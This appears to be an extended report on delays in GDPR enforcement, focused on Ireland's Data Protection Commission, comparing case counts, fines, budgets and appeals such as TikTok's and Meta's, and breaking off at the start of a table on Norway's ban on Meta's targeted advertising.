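Draft decisions are the closest thing to a common measure of output, and Ireland now has the most. The EDPB (2023) counted 1,436 drafts from lead authorities between May 2018 and early November 2023. Ireland had sent 382, followed by Germany with 154, the Netherlands with 133, Spain with 93 and France with 90. By May 2021, Ireland had sent four.

Most of the almost hundredfold increase in Ireland's totals between 2021 and 2023 reflects a change in how the DPC records settlements, not higher productivity. In November 2021 the EDPB adopted guidelines under which a lead authority should submit settlements to the cooperation procedure as decisions. The DPC had argued that this was unnecessary but complied, and by April 2023 settlements made up 233 of the 246 complaint cases it had submitted.

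The number of draft decisions an authority sends also depends on where companies have their headquarters. Italy's authority, with one of the largest budgets in the EU, had sent only ten, and Portugal's had sent one. Few multinational companies have their main European establishment in either country, so both authorities may be busy despite sending few drafts.

The ranking is different for fines. noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025) draws on EDPB statistics for 2018 to 2023. The 1.3% is an average that covers complaints and investigations that authorities opened themselves, so it is not the share of complaints that ended in a fine. The next table shows noyb's national figures alongside the EDPB's count of draft decisions and the 2022 budgets that Ryan collected.

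| Country | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 | Draft decisions as lead authority, to November 2023 | Budget in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | 3 | €1.7 million |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | 4 | €1.9 million |
| Cyprus | 3.12% | 45 | €0.9 million |
| Ireland | 0.26% | 382 | €23 million |
| Sweden | 0.25% | 79 | €12 million |
| Finland | 0.21% | 4 | €3.8 million |
| Poland | 0.18% | 7 | €9.2 million |
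| France | 0.10% | 90 | €24.3 million |
| Netherlands | 0.03% | 133 | €28.3 million |

Five countries issued fines in a smaller share of cases than Ireland did. The Slovak authority's share was 26 times as large as Ireland's, on less than a tenth of the budget. The table counts a small fine for a local shop the same as a fine of hundreds of millions of euros for Meta, so Slovakia's higher share doesn't mean it enforces the GDPR 26 times better. Irish fines averaged €476 million a year over the period, far more than in any other country. Noyb attributes most of the Irish sum to its own litigation and to the EDPB, which overruled the DPC in the largest cases.

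The split between many small fines and a few large ones continued in 2025. The trade publication GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025* lists Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia among the countries with many fines, while others imposed fewer but larger ones. Ireland's €531 million in fines was nearly half of the European total, and almost all of it came from the TikTok decision. The EDPB recorded 414 new cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350 the year before, and lead authorities issued 572 final decisions.

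Enforcement results do not closely follow budgets and staff numbers either. In 2021 Ryan and Toner found that Spain's authority, with a budget of €15.8 million, had sent 41 draft decisions, while Ireland's, with €19.1 million, had sent four. According to noyb, the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. Ireland's DPC had 295 staff and €29.1 million at the end of 2025, so it is no longer a small regulator. But a regulator with many staff can still lack particular skills. In 2021 only 9.7% of the 3,014 people working for EU data protection authorities were technology specialists, and 15 countries had four or fewer of them.

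### Slow cases outside Ireland

The speed of other authorities offers support to both critics and defenders of Ireland's DPC. The clearest evidence against the DPC comes from four similar complaints that noyb filed on the day the GDPR took effect, against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The French authority fined Google €50 million within about a year, according to noyb, while Ireland took more than four and a half years over the other three. The French authority had the advantage of not having to consult other authorities under the one-stop shop, because it decided that Google did not yet have a main establishment in the EU. But the DPC also spent three years on the Facebook complaint before it consulted anyone on a draft.

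National law may be one reason for the difference. *Irish DPC burns taxpayer money over delay cases* (2022), published by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reports that the law in many member states requires a decision within three to 12 months. The DPC took 46 months to produce its drafts on WhatsApp and Instagram.

Other authorities can be slow too. In October 2026 Norway's regulator fined Microsoft's advertising company Xandr €8.5 million over data from the dating app Grindr, six years after noyb complained. That month noyb also reported decisions from the Berlin authority on complaints it had filed in 2023 about political parties that targeted voters online in the 2021 federal election. By the time of those decisions, Germany had held its next federal election, in February 2025. About 46% of noyb's 890 cases across Europe were pending at the time of the decisions.

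The DPC has compared its record with those of other lead authorities, to which it passes complaints about companies such as Amazon and Uber. By April 2023, those authorities had concluded 49% of the 102 complaints it had sent them, while the DPC had concluded 75% of the complaints it led. The gap suggests that delay is not only an Irish problem. It is weaker evidence that the DPC is faster, because 102 complaints spread over many authorities is a small sample, and the DPC settled most of the complaints it led.

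Going to court is not necessarily quicker than going to a regulator. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, sued Facebook for access to his data in 2014. According to noyb's *Annual Report 2025 out now!* (2026), the case went to Austria's Supreme Court three times and to the EU's Court of Justice twice before the Supreme Court ruled in his favour in December 2025.

### What counts as a case

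All of these comparisons depend on what each authority counts. In 2025 the DPC recorded 16,160 new "cases", a term that covers any contact needing more than an initial reply, including requests for advice. Only 3,385 of them went on to its complaint-handling process. Four of its decisions that year imposed fines, equal to 0.12% of the complaints or 0.02% of the cases. A regulator could therefore move a long way up or down noyb's ranking by changing a definition, even if its work stayed the same.

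Cross-border case counts are also hard to compare between authorities. The authorities exchange files through a shared EU information system, and the EDPB warns that one entry in the system's case register may cover a single complaint, a group of complaints, or a request for help that will never lead to a decision. The DPC tends to group complaints by company and subject, so an authority that registers each complaint separately will seem to have more cases. The public register of final decisions is incomplete. By April 2023 it contained only 55 of the 221 Irish cases that had completed the procedure.

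Through its Key Concepts project, which all European data protection authorities worked on in 2025, the EDPB aims to collect data on their activities in a uniform way. If it succeeds, the Slovak and Irish authorities should define a complaint the same way, and a ranking like noyb's would become much more reliable. Uniform counts alone would not show how long cases take. In 2021 Ryan and Toner proposed that authorities publish the number of days each case takes from the first complaint to the draft decision, and from the draft to the final decision.

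## Why cases stalled in Ireland and elsewhere

Critics and defenders of the DPC have blamed its slow cases on the number of large companies it supervises, its budget, its procedure, Ireland's economic interests, delaying tactics by the parties and lax supervision by the European Commission. Purely Irish cases help to test these explanations because no foreign authority takes part in them, and the organisation under investigation is usually a public body that could not have chosen another regulator.

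### Cases that never left Ireland

In the Tullamore hospital case, four years and nine months passed between the final inquiry reports and a draft decision, which was not unusual. The table shows five domestic data breach cases from the Data Protection Commission's report for 2025.

| Organisation | Starting point | Step reached | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Dublin Education and Training Board | Breach notification, November 2018 | Final decision, June 2025 | 79 |
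| Health service (Tullamore hospital) | Opening of inquiry, October 2019 | Draft decision, December 2025 | 74 |
| Maynooth University | Breach notification, November 2018 | Final decision, November 2024 | 72 |
| University of Limerick | Last breach notification, January 2020 | Final decision, December 2025 | 71 |
| Permanent TSB, a bank | Breach notifications, May 2022 | Draft decision, August 2025 | 39 |

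The complaint about Facebook reached a draft decision after 40 months and a final decision after 55. All three domestic cases with a final decision took longer, although none of them faced objections from other countries or a vote at the EDPB. The sample overstates the typical delay because it comes from an annual report, which describes cases that have just reached a milestone and is more likely to include old cases than quick ones. Still, a purely domestic Irish case can take six years.

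In the Facebook case, the talks between authorities and the EDPB procedure took 425 of the 1,681 days. A single European regulator that investigated at the same pace would have saved about a quarter of the time, and the case would still have taken about 41 months. This weakens the argument that decentralised enforcement is slow because so many authorities have to agree.

The domestic cases are an imperfect control, however, because the same regulator handles them alongside the cross-border ones. The DPC says it directs its resources to where they benefit the most people, which would rank a hospital laboratory below a social network. The Tullamore file may have waited behind larger cases. If so, the one-stop shop delayed it indirectly, by giving the Irish regulator much of Europe's caseload against technology companies. The domestic cases are therefore evidence against blaming cooperation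 between authorities for the delays, but they don't show whether one authority has too much work.

### One regulator for most large technology companies

Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft all have their European headquarters in Ireland. According to The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog’s data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023), the ICCL's 2023 count found that eight companies accounted for 87% of cross-border complaints to the DPC: Meta, Google, Airbnb, Yahoo, Twitter, Microsoft, Apple and Tinder. The DPC's own figures attribute the same share to ten companies, perhaps because the ICCL counted subsidiaries such as WhatsApp with their parents.

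The DPC's lead role brings work beyond the cases themselves. In 2025 it received 1,015 requests for assistance from other European regulators and took part in more than 140 EDPB meetings. Delay in Dublin can also slow enforcement elsewhere. ICCL's *Economic & Reputational Risk of the DPC’s Failure* (2021), a submission to an Irish parliamentary committee, cites Johannes Caspar, then Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who acknowledged that regulators elsewhere may put off pursuing smaller companies at home until the DPC has penalised the largest multinationals.

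Concentration should also have advantages. A regulator that keeps dealing with the same eight companies gets to know their systems, and one ruling on a common practice can settle many complaints. The complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp all raised the question of whether a company can rely on its contract with users, yet each took more than four and a half years. If the DPC ranked cases by the number of people affected, these should have been near the front of the queue. Concentration can explain why there was a queue, but not why these complaints moved through it so slowly.

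### Money and staff

The DPC's funding rose by about €1 million (4%) to €29.12 million in 2025, while new cases rose by 45%. The DPC says the volume directly affected its response times. However, its budget has grown by about 52% since 2021.

Ryan argued in 2023 that a lack of funding did not appear to be the main cause of the delays, because the Irish budget was already among the five largest in the EU. In 2021 the ICCL had given money more weight, saying that slowing investment was probably a significant factor, but it also pointed to poor management. A former employee told the ICCL that handling complaints on the DPC's old computer system was like running a payroll with an abacus. An overhaul of the DPC's systems was still unfinished five years after the regulator had called it essential preparation for the GDPR.

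A top-five budget is weak evidence of adequate funding, because Ireland's needs depend on the companies it hosts. The Commission acknowledged in 2020 that the Irish and Luxembourg authorities might need more resources than their populations would suggest. In 2022 the DPC had almost as large a budget as the French authority, which serves a country with more than ten times as many people but leads far fewer cases against the largest platforms.

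The Tullamore file is better evidence that money was not enough. It sat between its final reports and a draft decision while the budget grew by half. The extra money may have prevented other delays, and investigators take time to recruit and train, but the fact-finding in this file was already complete.

### Procedure in Ireland and elsewhere

Irish inquiries alternate between drafting and comment. In the Tullamore and Facebook cases, the investigators ended their work with final reports. The DPC issued a statement of issues in two domestic inquiries that it opened in 2023, into the Central Bank of Ireland and the address database company An Post GeoDirectory. The statement summarises the facts established so far and lists the questions for the decision stage.

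The newer document, the statement of issues, has not obviously sped up fact-finding. It came 23 months after the start of the Central Bank inquiry and 28 months after the start of the GeoDirectory one, compared with 17 months for the Tullamore reports. Three cases are too few to establish a trend.

The rounds of comment do not seem to take up most of the time. In the Facebook case, the DPC took more than a year to write a draft, and the parties responded within weeks. Irish procedure requires more documents than a simpler system would, but it does not require an authority to spend a year on each one.

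Differences between national laws also cause problems in cross-border cases. Gentile and Lynskey (2022), in *Deficient by Design?*, an article on cross-border GDPR enforcement, point out that the lead authority applies its own national procedure once it takes over a complaint. The Norwegian and Czech authorities had already accepted complaints from organisations acting for individuals when the DPC asked for more information to decide whether the complaints were admissible, so the organisations had to prove their standing twice.

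Complainants' rights also differ by country. According to noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023), the French and Swedish authorities do not treat a complainant as a party to the case, and in Poland complainants have to travel to Warsaw and photograph their file with a phone. A complainant who is not a party cannot easily press for progress or answer the company's evidence, but the authority has one fewer set of submissions to deal with. France, where complainants are not parties, fined Google within about a year of noyb's complaint.

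Slow cases are common under other national procedures too. In May 2023, noyb reported that 85.9% of its more than 800 cases across Europe were undecided and that 58% had been waiting for over 18 months. The undecided share had fallen to about 46% by October 2026, partly because noyb had filed few new cases since. Many of its cases concern large companies and go to the same few lead authorities, so the figures are weaker evidence about countries that rarely lead a case.

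### The host country's interests

Ireland benefits from the jobs and tax that technology companies bring, which gives its government a reason not to want a regulator they fear. Even without favouritism, the government has a reason to underfund the regulator, because Irish taxpayers pay for investigations that mostly benefit people elsewhere. Gentile and Lynskey raise the same problem with Luxembourg, asking why people there should pay for the data protection of people in Sweden or Slovakia.

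Fines do give Ireland a financial incentive to enforce, because any money the DPC collects goes to the Irish treasury. The DPC had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by the end of 2025, about 140 times its budget for that year, but the government has received very little of it so far. The DPC keeps none of the money, so a large fine does not pay for the next inquiry.

The ICCL argued in 2021 that slow enforcement was an economic risk for Ireland because other countries would find ways around the DPC. To some extent they have. The French authority sanctioned Google under the ePrivacy Directive, an older law that covers cookies and has no one-stop shop, and France's highest administrative court upheld the sanction in January 2022. The Digital Services Act made the Commission, rather than Ireland, the main supervisor of the largest platforms. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president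 of the Commission, linked that choice to distrust of Ireland as an enforcer.

The evidence that Ireland's interests influenced individual cases is circumstantial. The government sets the DPC's budget and, according to Ryan, resisted calls for an independent review of it. The DPC did not complete its move from one commissioner to three until October 2025, more than four years after the ICCL called for two more. None of this shows that anyone asked the regulator to treat a company leniently, and a wish to protect multinationals cannot explain the slow cases against Irish universities.

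However, a slow lead authority faces few consequences. The GDPR provides no penalty for delay, and other authorities have limited means of forcing a case forward. According to the ICCL, the Belgian authority asked the DPC for help with an investigation of Facebook, and the DPC refused on a technical ground that the EDPB later rejected. Belgium's attempt to continue its own court case against Facebook then reached the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2021 that if a lead authority does not respond to a request for assistance, another authority may take provisional measures in its own country. Such measures protect people in that country for a time, but the main case stays with the slow authority.

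The ICCL also wrote that the European Court had described the DPC's conduct as "persistent administrative inertia". The phrase comes from the opinion of an Advocate General, who advises the court but does not decide the case. The quoted passage describes what happens when any lead authority fails to act, whether for lack of staff or "for whatever other reason", and is not a finding about Ireland. Gentile and Lynskey note that the Advocate General also wrote in this opinion that judging how well the GDPR is enforced requires facts and robust arguments.

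### Delay by companies and complainants

TikTok wrongly stated that it stored no European users' data in China, which led to a new investigation. It reported the error itself, but only after the DPC had sent its draft decision in the first inquiry to the other authorities, so that decision covered only remote access to the data from China.

Companies can also go to court before a final decision, as Meta did in December 2025 over a preliminary draft. The DPC reports that companies brought more court cases in 2025, both when it opened cross-border inquiries and when it concluded them.

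Smaller organisations can be obstructive too. Dublin's education and training board discovered malicious software on a web server that held data on about 13,000 people, mostly from student grant applications. The DPC asked the board to notify those people, but it did not do so until December 2020, more than two years after it learned of the breach. After seeing the draft decision, the board accepted every finding and apologised, and the DPC reduced the fine to well below the range it had proposed. An organisation can therefore earn a reduction for cooperating even late in a case.

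Complainants sometimes add to the delay. The DPC warns that people who use AI tools to write their complaints often submit inaccurate or invalid requests, which hinder the handling of their cases. Others keep a dispute going for years. A man who complained in 2010 about access to his exam scripts later got them but was still pursuing related points in the Irish courts at the end of 2025.

In the Facebook investigation, the best-documented case, three long waits for the DPC took up 64% of the time. Delaying tactics can therefore explain only part of how long it lasted.

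### Supervision by the European Commission

The Commission is responsible for ensuring that member states apply EU law, and it can take them to court if they don't. In January 2022 the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The ICCL argued that the Commission did not have enough information to monitor Ireland and needed to know how many cross-border cases the DPC received, what the DPC did about them and how long each step took.

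The Commission first answered that the EDPB was its main source of information. O'Reilly (2022), then the Ombudsman, replied in July that the Commission had its own duty to monitor the law and that the EDPB collected data for a different purpose. In October, the European Commission's *Commission reply to the European Ombudsman* (2022) instead cited a confidential overview that the DPC sent it roughly every two months. The overview covered the progress and timetable of the DPC's large inquiries, and the Commission considered it more useful than statistics.

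The European Ombudsman's *Decision on whether the European Commission collects sufficient information* of 19 December 2022 found the practice appropriate and in line with good administration. The Ombudsman wrote that without it she would have had "serious doubts" about the Commission's information. She suggested that the DPC fill in a standard table for each cross-border case, listing the company, the other authorities concerned, the dates of the key steps and the measures taken.

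The practice was newer than this suggests. The ICCL later pointed out that the Commission had received only two overviews between May 2018 and early 2022, in October and December 2021, both after the ICCL had raised the lack of data. The Ombudsman corrected her decision. *Data regulators told to provide regular reports on big tech investigations* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported that the Commission extended the practice to other countries in January 2023.

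In the decision, the Ombudsman examined whether the Commission was well informed, but expressly did not examine whether it should have done more. The Commission cannot tell a national authority how to handle a case, because EU law requires those authorities to be independent. It can only act against the state, and it has wide discretion over whether to do so. The Commission was also publicly sympathetic to Ireland. In January 2022 Didier Reynders, then the justice commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that the DPC was right to be cautious in the Facebook case.

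The Commission received the first overview in the same month that the DPC, after more than three years of investigation, sent its Facebook draft to other authorities. Earlier monitoring might have exposed the long waits, and the Ombudsman's proposed table would have let the Commission see where each case was waiting. A lack of supervision explains why nobody intervened, but it doesn't explain why the work was slow.

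### The DPC's defence

The DPC defends its methods partly on grounds of fairness. It gave organisations the chance to comment on its proposed findings in every decision it issued in 2025, including provisional ones. Gentile and Lynskey think GDPR fines can be so severe that courts might treat them as criminal penalties. That would require stricter safeguards under the European Convention on Human Rights. If a regulator skipped a hearing, a court could overturn its decision, and users would have to wait for a new one.

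The same article of the Convention also guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time, though. Fairness can justify several rounds of comment, but not the long periods in which nobody was commenting. It is too early to say whether careful drafting helps the largest decisions survive appeal, because appeals by Meta, LinkedIn and TikTok were still pending at the end of 2025.

The DPC also points to support from its peers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the DPC's report for 2022 showed that most authorities had agreed with every draft decision it circulated that year. But silence counts as agreement, and some of the silent authorities must later have voted against the DPC on at least part of a case, given the majority needed at the EDPB. Ryan has corrected his estimate of how often the EDPB overruled the DPC's decisions in EU cases from 75% to 67%, which is still a high share of a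 small number of cases.

Prevention is probably the stronger defence. The DPC recorded 1,222 supervision contacts with organisations in 2025, 498 of them in the multinational technology sector. It reported that such work led internet platforms to postpone or revise seven planned projects in 2022. Stopping a project that would have broken the law prevents the breach, which a fine several years later cannot do.

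The DPC can act quickly even after a breach has apparently begun. In September 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ alleged that an unnamed company was selling precise location data from people's phones. The DPC identified the company and, before the end of the year, got it to suspend its use of location data on Irish users. However, the suspension was voluntary and did not cover people in other countries.

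It is hard to know how much prevention achieves. A count of meetings does not show how many breaches they prevented, and a company may change a product for its own reasons. Outsiders rarely see what the DPC asked for or what the company refused. Prevention also does nothing for people whose data a company is already using unlawfully, as happened to Facebook's users throughout their case.

### Whether the design is at fault

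Gentile and Lynskey argue that the GDPR's cooperation system is flawed because it mixes EU rules with differing national procedures, gives the lead authority too much influence over the others, protects the parties' procedural rights poorly, and lets national enforcement strategies produce unequal protection.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's (DPC) inquiry into a data breach at Twitter shows how a lead authority can influence a case. The DPC limited the inquiry mainly to whether Twitter had reported and documented the breach properly. Several authorities wanted it to consider wider failures, such as poor security, but the European Data Protection Board found that the file did not contain enough material to decide on them. The German authorities suggested a fine of €7.3 million to €22 million, and the DPC imposed €450,000. By choosing the scope, the DPC had shaped the outcome long before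 the others could formally object.

This is a strong argument about the quality of decisions but a weaker explanation of their speed, because a narrow inquiry should be quicker than a broad one. The 2025 General Court judgment on the scope of investigations has reduced the problem, since the EDPB can now order a lead authority to investigate what it left out. That makes the authorities more equal but may lead to a second investigation.

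Gentile and Lynskey attribute many of the shortcomings to the failure of national authorities and the EDPB to use the system properly, not only to its design. They recommend that authorities cooperate more willingly and agree on the scope of a case before it starts, and that the EDPB be firmer with those that do not. If that fails, they suggest turning to the Commission, the courts or common procedural rules. The DPC's handling of a complaint against Microsoft in 2025 shows that cooperation can work. One authority objected to the DPC's draft decision, the two agreed on a revised version, and all the others accepted it without a dispute at the EDPB.

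Brito Bastos and Pałka responded to the same problems in 2023 by proposing a central regulator for cases of common European concern. Moving the largest platforms' cases to it would reduce the DPC's workload, so domestic Irish cases like Tullamore's might move sooner. But the new regulator would need its own investigators, procedures and priorities, and the GDPR would still set no deadline for its investigations unless legislators added one.

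## Appeals, suspended orders and uncollected fines

In April 2026, more than three years after the Facebook and Instagram decisions, Meta had paid none of the €390 million in fines because its appeal was pending. Companies could also challenge a central regulator's decisions in court, so centralising enforcement would not remove the appeal stage.

### How a fine becomes payable

In Ireland a company does not have to pay a fine from the Data Protection Commission (DPC) until a court has confirmed it. If the company accepts the decision, the DPC must ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine. If the company appeals, the case goes to the Circuit Court or the High Court, depending on the size of the fine, and the DPC cannot collect anything until the appeal is over. After confirmation, the company has 28 days to pay. The DPC publishes these rules with *Fines*, its public list of every fine and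 its status. They apply even to the smallest fine listed, €1,500.

Courts confirm fines fairly quickly when nobody appeals. Dublin's Circuit Court approved six unchallenged fines together in late 2022, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data watchdog to collect nearly €18m in GDPR-related fines*. The largest, a €17 million fine imposed on Meta that March, took about eight months to confirm.

The DPC's list gives this picture for 20 April 2026, with some related fines combined into one entry:

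| Status | Entries | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million | €17 million (Meta) |
| Pending appeal | 12 | €4,018 million | €1,200 million (Meta) |
| Not confirmed | 2 | €0.1 million | €98,000 (University of Limerick) |

The DPC had collected 60% of the listed fines but only 0.5% of their total value of €4.04 billion. Every fine above €17 million was under appeal. Eleven of the twelve appeals concerned Meta, TikTok or LinkedIn, and the other concerned Ireland's Department of Social Protection.

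The DPC imposed more than €530 million in fines in 2025 and collected €125,000, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). The newspaper presented the €125,000 as payment of fines imposed in 2025, but it was probably all the money the DPC received that year, whichever year the fines were imposed. The newspaper's figure for 2024, €582,500, cannot come from fines imposed in 2024, because the DPC has collected only €40,000 of those. It equals the total of three fines from 2022 and 2023. The €125,000 matches the fine on Dublin's education and training board, which had accepted the DPC's findings.

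The DPC told the newspaper that it considered none of the fines uncollectable. The unpaid billions are therefore evidence of delay, but it is too early to say that companies are escaping payment. The delay is long, as the oldest appeal on the list concerns a WhatsApp fine from August 2021. Companies also continue to file new appeals. The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026) appeared less than five weeks after the DPC's decision against the dating app.

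### The order to stop TikTok's transfers to China

TikTok let employees in China open European users' data remotely. Under the GDPR, a company that sends data outside the EU must generally make sure it gets essentially the same protection there, and giving someone there remote access counts as sending it. The DPC learned of the access through its routine contacts with TikTok. It opened its inquiry on 14 September 2021, according to the High Court judgment in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* (Mulcahy, 2025). Most of the later dates below come from Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*.

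| Date | Event | Effect on the transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2021 | DPC opens the inquiry | None |
| 30 April 2025 | DPC issues its decision | TikTok must comply within six months or stop them |
| 13 November 2025 | High Court grants a stay | TikTok may continue during its appeal |
| 30 April 2026 | Supreme Court dismisses the DPC's appeal against the stay | The stay remains in place |
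| 3 June 2026 | High Court upholds the breaches but cancels the orders | TikTok may continue until the DPC decides again |
| 29 July 2026 | High Court sends questions about the fine to the EU's Court of Justice | None |

The inquiry took 43 months, and only the last ten weeks came after the DPC sent its draft to the other authorities. None of them forced a dispute. The DPC fined TikTok €485 million for not showing that the data was adequately protected and €45 million for not telling users about the transfers.

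The DPC opened the second inquiry in July 2025 because of TikTok's inaccurate statements about storing data in China. If that inquiry takes as long as the first, its decision will come in early 2029, and TikTok will be able to appeal that decision too.

TikTok appealed the first decision on 27 May 2025. According to Casemine's *National Procedural Autonomy and Stays of GDPR Supervisory Decisions*, an appeal automatically freezes a fine but leaves the regulator's orders in force, so TikTok had to ask the High Court for a stay. It argued mainly on grounds of cost, according to The Irish Times' *DPC order will cost TikTok $3bn in losses, court told* (2025). The order would have forced TikTok to cut off data access for thousands of employees in China by late March 2026, according to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*.

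Mulcahy granted the stay because he thought it carried the least risk of injustice. Irish Legal News' *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok* reports two of the conditions. TikTok had to do what it could to get its appeal heard by March 2026, and it had to tell its users about the DPC's decision in clear language. The first condition kept the stay from running indefinitely, and the appeal opened by early March. The second gave users a warning in place of the protection they had temporarily lost, though it helps only those prepared to leave the app.

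The DPC challenged the stay, arguing that EU law, not Irish law, should determine when a court may suspend a GDPR decision. It had a practical reason to want a European test, because an Irish stay suspends protection for users in every member state. The Supreme Court agreed on 23 December 2025 to hear the case, and four months later its five judges unanimously held that national law sets the test, as the Irish Examiner's *Supreme Court finds for TikTok in its dispute* reported.

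The DPC lost, but the judgment should help it in later cases. *Raising the bar*, an analysis by the law firm Matheson, explains that a company seeking a stay must now show a strong case that is likely to succeed at trial before the court considers the harm to each side. Even serious harm to the company does not guarantee a stay. The Supreme Court said that courts should stay regulatory decisions affecting the general public only in the most exceptional circumstances.

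The High Court ruled on the main appeal on 3 June 2026, just over a year after TikTok filed it. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports that TikTok raised 11 grounds, most of which failed. The court rejected TikTok's argument that a company need only satisfy itself that data will be safe abroad, and held that the company must be able to demonstrate it. It also held that a regulator may find a breach by identifying a gap in the company's assessment, without studying Chinese law itself. This should shorten later inquiries into transfers, because proving what a foreign state's agencies can do with data takes a long time.

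The court also found two errors in the DPC's decision. The DPC had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok had submitted, and had concluded, without explaining why, that the privacy measures in TikTok's Project Clover, such as replacing names with codes, did not justify a milder order. Neither error affected the finding that TikTok had broken the law, but both might have affected the orders, so the court cancelled them and sent the question of what to order back to the DPC.

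TikTok could therefore continue the transfers despite losing on the law (Newman, 2026, *Irish court upholds TikTok GDPR findings, orders review of data transfer measures*). The €530 million fine was also unsettled. In July the High Court referred four questions on Article 83 of the GDPR, which governs fines, to the Court of Justice, and it will need the answers before it can decide on the fine.

### Three other lawsuits

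The DPC fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024, and the company went to court. The parties then disagreed about what type of appeal the law provides. In a full rehearing, the court would weigh the evidence again and could reach its own view, while in a narrower review it would look only for serious errors. The dispute was still unresolved almost two years after the fine, when the Irish Times published *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026). A ruling should settle the matter for companies that appeal later.

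In December 2025, Meta sued over the DPC's preliminary draft decision on a user's 2018 request for a copy of their data. Suing before the final decision can save time if the regulator has made a mistake, because the court can correct it before the other authorities begin work on the case. If Meta loses, however, the DPC must still finish its draft and consult the other authorities. Meta could then appeal against the final decision, taking the same request through the Irish courts a second time.

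WhatsApp sued the EDPB as well as the DPC. De Bandt's *WhatsApp Ireland ruling in case C-97/23 P unlocks direct challenges*, a law firm's case note, traces the dispute to late 2018, when the DPC began investigating whether WhatsApp told people enough about how it used their data. The national authorities could not agree on the DPC's draft, so the EDPB settled the matter with a binding decision in 2021, and the DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million that August. WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's decision (case T-709/21), but the court refused to hear the case in December 2022, ruling that WhatsApp could not challenge the decision directly.

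The Court of Justice overturned this on 10 February 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The action brought by WhatsApp Ireland against Binding Decision 1/2021* (2026), the EDPB's decision directly concerns WhatsApp, so the company may challenge it. The case went back to the General Court, which must now rule on the substance, including whether WhatsApp broke the GDPR. The ruling that a court could hear the complaint came four and a half years after the fine.

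The delay affects more than one company. In January 2026 the DPC said that many of its fines depended on the WhatsApp case. Irish judges cannot declare an EU body's decision invalid, so an Irish appeal against a fine based on an EDPB decision may have to wait for the EU courts.

### The case for letting the courts take their time

Fines of this size are a strong reason for full judicial review. The DPC opens a case, decides whether the company broke the law and sets the amount, and no judge is involved until afterwards. *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports TikTok's argument that its fines of €485 million and €45 million are so severe that they are "criminal" or penal. Even if a court rejects that label, a company facing such a sum should be able to have the evidence and reasoning tested by someone who did not conduct the investigation.

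The TikTok judgment is also good evidence that regulators get things wrong. Without the stay, TikTok would have had to start cutting off its Chinese staff about ten weeks before the High Court cancelled the order. The $3 billion loss estimate came from TikTok, which had every reason to make it high, but even a much smaller loss would have been hard to justify for an order that was later cancelled. WhatsApp was also right that the General Court should have heard its case.

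These examples do not justify every year of delay. The DPC could probably have avoided its two errors in the TikTok case by reading one more expert opinion and explaining its view of Project Clover, which would have added little time to a 43-month inquiry. Court review of the substance does not have to be slow either, since the High Court took only about a year to rule on the breaches.

Much of the rest of the time has gone on three procedural questions: which test applies to a stay, what type of appeal a company has, and whether it can sue the EDPB. Two of these have now been answered at the highest level, and the Supreme Court has taken up the third. The present backlog may therefore exist partly because a young law is being litigated for the first time, in which case later appeals should move faster. But companies with billions at stake will look for new questions to raise, and the four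 questions about Article 83 may hold up other appeals against fines.

### What delay does to orders

A fine punishes past conduct, so delay matters relatively little, except that it weakens deterrence. The €45 million part of TikTok's fine is for a breach that ended in December 2022, when the company improved its privacy policy, so whether TikTok pays in 2026 or 2029 makes no practical difference to users.

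An order is meant to stop ongoing conduct. Each month without one, staff in China can still open European users' data, and paying the €485 million later will not undo that.

The stay accounts for only a small part of this loss. TikTok's deadline would have been late March 2026, and the High Court cancelled the orders on 3 June, so the stay spared the company about ten weeks of compliance. Sending the orders back to the DPC is likely to make users wait longer, because the regulator has to reconsider the evidence, probably consult the other authorities again, and then give TikTok time to comply with any new order, which TikTok could also appeal.

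Google may be the next to test the stricter rule on stays. On 21 September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined it €403 million over its use of location data and gave it six months to comply, until about 21 March 2027. If Google appeals, it will not have to pay the fine until the courts decide, but the order will continue to apply unless Google persuades a judge that it has a strong case. The DPC opened its inquiry in February 2020 and examined Google's conduct only up to that month, so users will have waited more than seven years by the compliance deadline, even if no court suspends the order.

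## Urgent powers and the new statutory deadlines

In the longest cases, regulators take years to make an order, and only then can a company ask a court to suspend it. Article 66 of the GDPR lets authorities act sooner in urgent cases. A concerned authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights can bypass the cooperation procedure and order measures on its own territory for up to three months. If it wants final measures, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which is due within two weeks and needs only a simple majority. An authority can also go straight to the EDPB if the authority in charge has failed to act on an urgent problem.

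### Norway's ban on Meta's targeted advertising

Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA). In its decisions on Facebook and Instagram at the end of 2022, the DPC gave Meta three months to bring its advertising into line with the law. By July 2023 the Norwegian authority considered Meta to be still profiling people illegally, based on where they were, what content interested them and what they published, according to Compliance Chief 360's *Norway Threatens to Fine Meta Over ‘Illegal’ Behavioral Advertising*.

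The authority banned Meta from relying on two legal bases to use Norwegians' data for behavioural advertising, which is based on profiles of users. One was the contract with users, which the EDPB had already rejected as a basis. The other was "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without consent for its own purposes unless people's rights outweigh those purposes.

| Date | Event | Days since Norway's order |
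|---|---|---|
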